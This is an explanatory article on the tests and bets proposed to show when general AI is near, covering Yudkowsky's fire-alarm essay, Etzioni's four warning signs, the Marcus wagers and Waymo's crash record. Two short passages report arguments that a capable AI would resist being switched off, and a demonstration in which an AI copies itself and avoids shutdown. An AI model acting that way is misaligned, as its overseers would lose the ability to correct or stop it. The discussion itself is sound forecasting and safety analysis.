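# Tests and public bets that AI skeptics proposed to show when general AI is near

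## The demand for a sign that general AI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence across tasks. An example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, learn to repair an unfamiliar pump and plan a funeral, each about as dependably as a capable adult. Experts have never agreed on when AGI will arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collected opinions from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and several others, which varied as widely as the title suggests. When an interviewer pressed them for a specific year in 2018, Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200.

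Since 2020, several skeptics (here, people who doubt that AGI is near or that current methods lead to it) have named achievements that would change their minds. Some have bet money that AI would not accomplish these things by a set date.

Without an agreed sign that AGI is near, someone who thinks it is five years off and someone who thinks it is fifty years off can't show each other wrong today. Both expect next year's systems to be better than this year's but still make some embarrassing mistakes. When a new system comes out, the first person points to the improvement, the second points to the mistakes, and both feel confirmed in their views. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, commits its author to a specific date, which is more than most people do, but anyone who disagrees has to wait until then to settle the question.

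A named sign gives the two sides something to check earlier. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She also thinks that some feat, such as an AI running a small shop unaided for a year, has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is not. The feat has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as probable if AGI is near as if it is not. Her odds start at 1 to 4. If the feat appears by 2030, she multiplies them by 4 and gets even odds, or 50%. If it does not, she multiplies them by 20/80, and her odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. A feat that both camps consider equally likely has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however impressive it looks.

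A bet adds a financial penalty for being wrong. It also requires both sides to agree on a date and rules before either knows the outcome, which may matter more than the money.

### What a sign can prove

It is hard to tell when general AI is near partly because general intelligence is poorly understood. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called it a "pre-paradigmatic concept". Researchers know roughly what goes into it, such as memory and planning, but cannot yet say which combinations would count. Without a measure of generality, people look for an achievement they can use instead.

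The oldest proxy for general AI is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine would pass if the judge typed to both for two hours, on subjects such as football and long division, and then guessed no better than chance.

What passing a test would prove depends on whether the test is a necessary or a sufficient sign. A necessary sign must appear if AGI is near. Following the plot of an unfamiliar film is a plausible example, because nearly every adult can do it. A sufficient sign shows that AGI is near once it appears. Good examples are scarce. Many people would once have suggested beating the world's best chess players, but Ngo observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that systems far less general than anyone expected have solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess. *Towards Better Milestones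 for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, adds the bar exam, a proxy for practicing law that turned out to be easier for AI than the job itself.

In the onlooker's calculation, a strictly necessary sign has a 100% chance of appearing if AGI is near, so its absence shows that AGI is not near. A strictly sufficient sign has no chance of appearing if AGI is far away, so its presence shows that AGI is near. A skeptic who argues from what AI still cannot do therefore needs a necessary sign, while someone who argues from what AI has just done needs a sufficient one. Much of the quarrelling over "moved goalposts" starts when people on both sides switch between the two.

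A warning sign must also be an achievement expected to come early enough before AGI to leave time to prepare. A self-driving car might qualify if it turned out to be much easier to build than general intelligence. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a later attempt to imagine events that would alarm the public, considers AI employees that cause a few spectacular problems, but largely dismisses them because they would come too soon before human-level AI to be much of a warning.

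Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide who has won a bet, such as "a score of at least 90% on this published set of questions before 1 January 2028". Loose rules can leave a question with no answer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) asked whether the 2018 contest would bring "significant progress". A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too large". Seventy-two forecasters put the chance of significant progress at 33%, and in June 2018 the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

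Strict rules can also fail to measure what the bettors care about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus admitted that a "crash" is hard to define and used public revenue figures instead. One criterion is a quarter in which Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus, the AI critic discussed below.) Marcus gave himself about a 4% chance of losing, mostly through accidents such as fraud at one of the companies, which could make him lose even if he were right about the market.

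### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that no sign, however well worded, could bring the two camps to agree. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay on the subject.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They gave groups of three students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others look calm, so everybody concludes that nothing is wrong.

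Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm ends this even though it is not good evidence of fire. He could not remember ever hearing an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire, and smoke under a door is a much better indication. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thought AGI would never have an alarm in this sense. There might be plenty of signs that it was near, but people would always be able to argue about them.

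One of Yudkowsky's reasons was historical. In 1901, two years before the brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. The date depends on the few people who know most, but everyone else estimates it from their own knowledge.

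Researchers who called AGI distant also often cited how hard it was to get anything working with the tools they had. Yudkowsky asked how far back one would have to go before a single computer-science graduate with current tools could reproduce in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Frontier work always feels hard to the people doing it, so they cannot rely on it feeling easy as a sign that AGI is near.

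Yudkowsky argued that because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine could win at chess with narrow techniques. He took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods looked more general. Yet he granted that a critic could say narrow techniques were enough for Go too, and that nobody could refute the critic without watching a thousand Earths and counting how often a Go victory comes ten years before AGI. The likelihood ratios in the onlooker's calculation are therefore guesses, and the two camps disagree about them.

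Yudkowsky concluded that work on AI safety should not wait for a signal. He wrote that there would be no alarm "that is not an actual running AGI".

### The least impressive feat

The essay recounts a conference where Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years.

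Nobody spoke at first. Then two panelists answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, on which the best systems then scored between 50 and 60%. This panelist was quite confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within months, a paper reported results of up to 70%.

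Yudkowsky did not name the conference. It may have been a January 2017 meeting that he attended, whose programme Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017*. The programme lists a panel on human-level AI that included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who was at the conference according to Yudkowsky's essay, and Oren Etzioni, who published his own warning signs three years later. The dates also fit, but this is still a guess.

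Yudkowsky inferred from the silence that the panel's confidence rested on no model of progress at all. He reasoned that someone who knows what AI cannot do in ten years ought to have a list of weaker things it cannot do in two. That is a fair challenge, but the silence is weak evidence for so large a conclusion. The story comes from a single account, and the panelists had seconds to answer in front of their peers. The question also asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which is by definition at the point where anyone would become unsure. The panel would probably have found it easier to name any impossible feat. A person can be vague about where the boundary lies and still have good grounds for placing AGI well beyond it.

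Other readers objected to the history. In the MetaFilter discussion *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader remarked that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive, so the usual error was to expect it too soon. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Yudkowsky had conceded that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, and claimed only that the feeling behind the words carries no information about the date. But it does reveal a problem with his examples. He chose flight and fission, where the doubters were wrong, and did not count the cases where they were right.

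He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans only after 121 years. A random part of the sample was asked about every *task* instead, and their forecast reached 50% after 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that respondents were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. Commenters on the LessWrong post of the essay attributed it to the order of the questions. The first group had just given dates for four particular occupations and then for one they expected to be automated especially late, so to be consistent they put "all occupations" later still. On either explanation, forecasts for nearly the same event differed by 77 years because it was described differently, which should worry anyone who drafts resolution criteria.

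The same experts did far better at predicting specific achievements. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their 2016 forecasts and found that they had correctly expected, for example, that AI would write high-school history essays by about 2023. In one batch of milestones, their only mistake was being 90% sure that AI would have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds by then. The author would have been in awe if a second survey six years later hadn't cast doubt on the first. Even this qualified success is evidence against the idea that researchers have no models at all, and it suggests that asking about specific achievements is more useful than asking when AGI will arrive.

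Perhaps the best reply to the essay came from a LessWrong commenter, who argued that people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to. If so, a group could choose an advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one, and train itself to respond when it comes. A bet is a small version of such a drill, since two people agree beforehand what they will concede and when. It could create the common knowledge that Yudkowsky said was missing, though only among the bettors and whoever is watching.

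### Collecting the claims

Another commenter suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be. Something similar happened in 2020, after Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article naming four "canaries in the coal mines" of AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, briefly listed the four. In *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*, Ngo (2020) cited Etzioni's article and asked LessWrong readers what other sources had identified warning signs for AGI.

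The request turned up little of what he wanted. One respondent pointed to a list by the research group AI Impacts of reasons people give for thinking that current methods will not lead to human-level AI, and proposed treating the removal of each obstacle as a warning sign. For example, the objection "Current methods can't build good, explanatory causal models" would become a warning sign when some system does build them. Such a sign is at best necessary for human-level AI, because it removes one reason for doubt but leaves the others. The example also had no date or rule for deciding when a causal model is "good".

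The next year, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to find such signs in *Artificial Canaries*. Experts name milestones and work together to graph which ones depend on which. An early milestone that many later ones depend on can then serve as the canary.

Meanwhile, people had begun to bet money on the question. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Most of the later offers came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about current AI. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on his expectation of AGI by 2029. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior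 AGI*, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

*Bulls vs Bears*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, nonetheless complained that Marcus would not commit to "a line in the sand" beyond which he would admit error. That was a little unfair, since Marcus had already offered to bet Musk half a million dollars, although Musk never accepted and so the offer bound neither of them. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus did agree on terms for a bet on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

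| Year | Who | What AI had to do | Deadline | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Mitchell Kapor against Ray Kurzweil | Pass a Turing test | 2029 | $20,000 |
| By 2017 | Two panelists, answering Yudkowsky | Put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them; score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas | Two years | None |
| 2020 | Oren Etzioni | Formulate its own learning problems; drive cars with no human help; work as a doctor; pass limited versions of the Turing test | None | None |
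| 2022 | Wadhwa and Marcus, to Elon Musk | Reach AGI | 2029 | $500,000 (offer) |
| 2024 | Marcus, to Elon Musk | Be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Up to $10 million (offer) |
| 2024 | Marcus and Brundage | Perform 8 of 10 listed tasks | End of 2027 | $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage |

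## Etzioni's four warning signs and what they were meant to prove

Oren Etzioni published his four warning signs in MIT Technology Review in late February 2020, in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He was answering writers such as Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that an AI far more capable than humans could threaten their existence. Etzioni found this too speculative and wanted to know what people would see beforehand if such an AI were coming. He compared the signs to the canaries that miners once carried underground, which collapsed from bad air while the miners still had time to get out.

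Etzioni explained his motive in an October 2020 interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He was tired of saying that AGI was a long way off and hearing that it could happen in five years, when neither side could prove its case. The appearance of any one of his signs would mean that AI was a lot closer than he had thought. Until then, he considered AGI hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out".

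### What Etzioni would accept

One sign is a machine that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni's human example is a teenager who decides to learn to drive because she wants to be independent of her parents. She signs up for lessons, notices that she is bad at parallel parking, works out that her angle was wrong, and listens when the instructor explains the side mirrors. In machine learning, engineers do nearly all of this for the program. They decide what it should learn, label the examples and write the loss function, a formula for how wrong its answers are. The program then searches the data for patterns that reduce the loss. Etzioni compared the program to a baby penguin, which eats fish its parents have caught and chewed. He thought this sign was the most interesting of the four. It is also the most closely tied to generality, because a system that could set up its own learning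 would not need engineers to start again for every new task.

Another sign is driving at human level. Etzioni worried that self-driving cars could fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street. He was happy to have limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but said they would not count as the sign. A taxi service that crashed less often than human drivers would not meet it if the service ran only on streets and in weather its operator had chosen.

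Etzioni's AI doctor must interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with circumstances that nobody anticipated. This is far more than reading medical images, which software could already do with superhuman accuracy. The AI doctor does not have to pass for human. Etzioni did not say whether it must also examine patients by hand or operate on them, requirements that would make the sign much harder to reach.

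Etzioni's last sign is a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic" with an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. He told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered that it didn't know that one. He used the term "limited Turing test" to mean a few minutes of conversation that included questions like this.

Etzioni left the full Turing test off the list because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, so the result would come too late to serve as a warning. He meant a more demanding test than the usual one, which he agreed in the interview measures how gullible the judge is. He would first give the machine the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay questions, and only then chat with it about movies and the weather.

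Etzioni left out Go because he considered AlphaGo's win over the champion Lee Sedol a human victory. DeepMind's team had framed the problem and designed the solution, and applying such a success to the next task took years of hard work. Even AlphaZero, a later program that learned world-class Go in a few hours, could not handle a much wider range of tasks than it had in 2017. He also had in mind the 1950s, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and people concluded that human-level intelligence was very close.

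### The argument for waiting

Etzioni used his signs to argue that nobody needed to prepare for AGI yet. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. None of the signs has appeared.
2. At least one of them will appear before human-level AI does.
3. Once a sign appears, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and to identify red lines that people do not want AI to cross.
4. Therefore, preparation can wait until a sign appears.

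He also thought that worrying early distracted people from problems AI was already causing, such as its effect on employment and its potential for discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring.

In February 2020, few people would have claimed that the signs had appeared. The closest case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It raised the best score by a language model on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, while humans score about 92%. But Etzioni didn't set a pass mark for any of his signs or say who would judge them, so two fair-minded people could listen to the same ten-minute conversation with a machine about Napoleon and disagree about whether it was substantive.

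The claim that a sign will come before AGI is modest, because only one of the four has to appear in time. Suppose each has a 70% chance of appearing at least five years before AGI. If the four are independent, the chance that none appears that early is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If they all depend on the same missing ability, that chance could be as high as 30%. Etzioni's own descriptions suggest the signs are closely linked, so a single late breakthrough might produce several at once. An AI driver has to deal with human drivers, an AI doctor has to understand patients, and he complained that AI could not hold a conversation because it did not understand people's motives.

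AI may also develop in a different order from the one Etzioni expected. In the interview he asked whether programs like GPT-3, which learn from vastly more text than any person reads, might be an alternative route to intelligence, much as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird. An AI that took such a route might become a good scientist before it became a good driver. Even if the abilities come in the expected order, people may not see them in use. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, posted the week Etzioni's article appeared, Aryeh Englander pointed out that safety concerns could keep capable systems from being deployed. Someone who counted driverless cars on the road would then miss the sign. Englander also argued, in Etzioni's favor, that people will have to solve smaller versions of the AI safety problem before they put AI drivers and doctors to work. It is uncertain whether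 those solutions would work for AGI.

The weakest premise is that the signs would leave "ample time" to prepare. Etzioni did not estimate the interval between a sign and AGI or give a reason to think it would be long. A critic who answered his article paragraph by paragraph passed over self-driving cars but agreed that each of the other three signs would mean AGI was close. That was the problem, since preparation might take many years. Waiting for a sign works only if the interval is long enough for people to agree that the sign has appeared and then prepare. If they argue for two years and then need seven to prepare, but AGI arrives six years after the sign, the safeguards are three years late.

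Etzioni rejected the full Turing test because an AI would pass it too late for it to serve as a warning, but his own signs would also come late, though not as late. An AI doctor that can handle any case a clinic sees already has much of what AGI requires. An easier sign would come earlier, but engineers might reach it by narrow methods, as they did with chess.

Writing as COVID-19 was beginning to spread, the critic compared Etzioni's argument to opposing pandemic funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2019 on the grounds that a local epidemic would always come first and funding could start then. A local epidemic does come first, but it may leave only a few weeks, which is too little time to train staff and build laboratories. A reliable warning is therefore useless if it comes too late to act on. The comparison doesn't settle whether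 Etzioni's signs would come too late, because nobody knows how quickly AI would get from a competent doctor to AGI.

How much time is "ample" also depends on what people have to build. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that switching off a superintelligent machine won't work. The usual reasoning is that a machine can't achieve its goals once it is turned off, so a sufficiently clever one would try to prevent this. If that is right, a robust off-switch is an unsolved research problem, and nobody can promise to solve it between a warning sign and the arrival of AGI.

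Etzioni compared the argument for preparing anyway to Blaise Pascal's argument that it is worth acting as if the Christian God exists, however unlikely this is, because the alternative might be everlasting hell. Etzioni replied that one can equally well imagine a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act, so the threat of infinite harm can justify anything. This is a fair objection to preparing for very unlikely events. But the critic thought AGI was much more likely to come soon than a house fire, which people do insure against.

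Bostrom's argument did not depend on AGI being close. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Etzioni, had already argued that work should start well in advance because the problem may be hard. Englander thought Etzioni would probably agree that people should worry a lot sooner if the time between the signs and AGI was short. If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about the length of that time, which neither had estimated. By October, Etzioni was also saying that he did not want people to "rest on our laurels", although the work he recommended was research on language and on cooperation between humans and AI.

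### How far a sign should move an estimate

Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and decides to check for one of Etzioni's signs after five. She thinks the sign has a 90% chance of appearing by year five if AGI will arrive within the ten years, and a 30% chance if it won't.

Out of 1,000 possible futures, AGI arrives within ten years in 100, and the sign appears in 90 of these. AGI does not arrive in the other 900, but the sign still appears in 270 of them. If she sees the sign, she is in one of 360 futures, of which 90 lead to AGI, so her estimate rises to 25%. If she does not see it, she is in one of the remaining 640, of which 10 lead to AGI, so her estimate falls to about 1.6%.

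If *p* is her starting estimate of the chance that AGI is near, *a* is the chance of seeing the sign if AGI is near, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if AGI is not near, then her estimate after seeing the sign is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). If she does not see the sign, she replaces *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b*.

These numbers favor Etzioni, since the missing sign makes AGI within ten years look about six times less likely. Even so, 1.6% is one chance in 64, which is much higher than the tiny probability in Pascal's wager.

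Now suppose engineers get cars to drive themselves by a narrow method, such as mapping every street in detail and having staff take over remotely when a car gets stuck. The chance of seeing the sign when AGI is not near rises from 30% to, say, 80%. The sign now appears in 720 of the 900 futures without AGI, and seeing it raises her estimate only from 10% to 11%.

If AGI can arrive by a route that bypasses the sign, the sign's absence is weaker evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose the sign has only a 50% chance of appearing when AGI is near. Its absence then lowers her estimate of the chance that AGI is near to about 7%, which does little to reassure someone who wants to wait.

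| Assumption | Chance of the sign if AGI is near | Chance of the sign if AGI is not near | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign works as intended | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Engineers find a narrow route to the sign | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.3% |
| AGI can arrive without the sign | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7.4% |

If a sign always comes about five years before AGI, its absence today also shows only that AGI is at least five years away, not that it is fifty years away. The missing signs could show that AGI was "decades, maybe even centuries" away only if they would appear decades before it. Etzioni gave no reason to think they would, and it seems unlikely for signs that require so many human abilities. He may have been right that AGI was decades away, but he needed another argument to show it.

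### Choosing signs from a map

Etzioni chose his signs using his own judgment and called the list illustrative. Cremer and Whittlestone, who cited his article, wanted experts to derive the signs from a map of milestones instead, so that anyone could see why each sign was on the list.

They advised asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than directly for the milestones on the way to AGI, which are outside their expertise. They also advised asking psychologists which human abilities they find missing in machines. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. For example, if researchers say that their systems forget old skills when they learn new ones, a milestone is a system that keeps the old ones.

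The experts then draw a causal map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible. Each expert can draw a map and merge it with the others in a discussion, or the whole group can draw one together and vote where it cannot agree. The warning signs are the milestones with many arrows going out, or a bottleneck that blocks the only path to something important.

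To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews that Cremer had carried out with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. She had asked what prevents current methods from reaching "high-level machine intelligence", which the two defined as matching an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They drew the map themselves, without the group of experts that their method calls for, and admitted that it was far from definitive. They found three candidates:

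- Representations that keep the parts of a scene or sentence separate and attach each property to the right thing. A system with this ability would know which object is red in "the red cup is on the blue tray". Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, the formation of concepts and flexible memory all depend on it.
- Flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, reuse it and revise what it believed earlier when it learns something new. This would help it to keep learning continually.
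- The use of concepts for things that are not visible, such as a person's intentions. They thought this ability depends on handling abstract concepts, and that reasoning about causes depends on it in turn.

By this method, most of Etzioni's signs would come too late. Driving and medicine would have many arrows coming in and few going out, because they need many other abilities and do not obviously unlock the next ones. A machine that formulates its own learning problems would be a better sign, since it could use that ability to acquire many others. However, it is easier to recognize a car with nobody at the wheel than to say when a system acquired flexible memory. To bet on one of Cremer and Whittlestone's signs, someone would first have to turn it into a test, and engineers might then find a narrow way to pass it.

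Cremer and Whittlestone did not promise ample time either, warning that some signs might lead to very rapid progress on everything that depends on them. They suggested that future maps include estimates of the delays. Their practical conclusion was nearly the opposite of Etzioni's. They favored a low threshold for what counts as a sign, because missing a real one could be much worse than spending some effort watching a false one. They also saw a risk in their own method, which was that a good map of the obstacles to AGI would help researchers overcome them.

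The method also depends on the experts, who may be overconfident or hard to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses experts to translate AI capabilities into estimates of risk. It gives them calibration exercises and has skilled forecasters question their reasoning. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that such experts are scarce and expensive to consult, and that few know both AI development and the fields where AI might do harm.

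A map shows which milestones depend on which, but not how much anyone should change their mind when one of them is reached. To measure this, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned the events the interviewees mentioned into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their beliefs. A question scores well if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's estimate a lot. In the example above, checking for the sign changes the estimate by about 11 percentage points on average, but by only about 2 once engineers have found a narrow route.

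Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test scored only 0.27% of the maximum on this measure. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.34%. But McCaslin and colleagues were asking about human extinction from AI by 2100, so the bet might do much better as a sign that AGI is near.

The same difference matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which describes 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half not, who spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities were not strong candidates, perhaps because both groups already thought it about 90% likely that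 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The risk skeptics were more interested in real demonstrations of danger, such as an AI that copies itself and avoids being shut down.

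## Has it happened? Self-driving cars and AI doctors

Two of Etzioni's signs, self-driving cars and AI doctors, require a machine to work with the public, under laws, in jobs where mistakes can injure people. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities, and AI systems have outscored doctors on some tests of diagnosis, so at least one of these signs may have appeared.

Etzioni's criterion for self-driving cars was "human-level driving", which people interpret in different ways. It could mean that the cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the cities where they run, that they can drive anywhere a person can, or that they have replaced human drivers in large numbers.

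### Waymo's crash record

Nearly all the American evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Passengers order a car through an app and ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. Most are in a few places: Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver.

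Tesla, Motional and Amazon's Zoox are expanding too, but it is hard to tell how well their cars drive. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars have driven. Unlike Waymo, these three do not volunteer their driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

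*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent comparison of crashes involving driverless cars and human drivers. For most of the period it covers, driverless-car companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To account for this difference, the researchers read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

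This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. They found no sign that very cautious driving, such as braking when nobody expects it, caused the cars to be hit more often.

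The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Empty seats might explain part of the drop in injuries, but not the drop in crashes of every kind.

Waymo publishes a larger comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It uses police records of human crashes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies the same approach to an earlier 56.7 million miles.

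On these figures, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without it, the reduction would still be about three quarters. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

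Waymo has an interest in good results about its own cars, but the insurers' researchers found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes from older and smaller data. The numbers for deaths are much less certain. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles are too few for a separate comparison of deaths, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo also says that the cities get almost no snow and that the comparison does not adjust for differences in the time of day at which people and its cars drive.

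Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many have old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. This doesn't make the streets less safe, but it affects what the result shows about intelligence, because a machine can have fewer accidents than the average driver by never getting drunk, even if it understands a street no better than a sober person does.

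If human-level driving means fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in selected cities, this sign has appeared. Etzioni worried that a self-driving car would fail when somebody in a wheelchair crossed the road. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but it does not count wheelchair users separately.

### Where the cars still cannot go

Engineers grade automated cars on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, meaning they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. They drive only on streets the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A Level 5 car could drive under all conditions, and IIHS says none exists yet.

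Waymo's cars have had particular trouble on freeways. The company began driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled its fleet in June to change the software, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. That November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country.

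The favorable crash figures exclude freeways, so they do not cover any of this. The cars have also had problems on ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that entered flooded roads and cars that passed school buses while children might have been getting off.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the company's recall notice on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, describes a crash on May 8, 2026. Police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when an officer signaled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. A learner driver would have known that the officer was still there. Waymo has since updated the software. The update could be a special rule about police officers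 or a general ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, and only the second would be much of a step toward AGI.

On the reading that the car must be able to drive anywhere a person can, the sign is not met.

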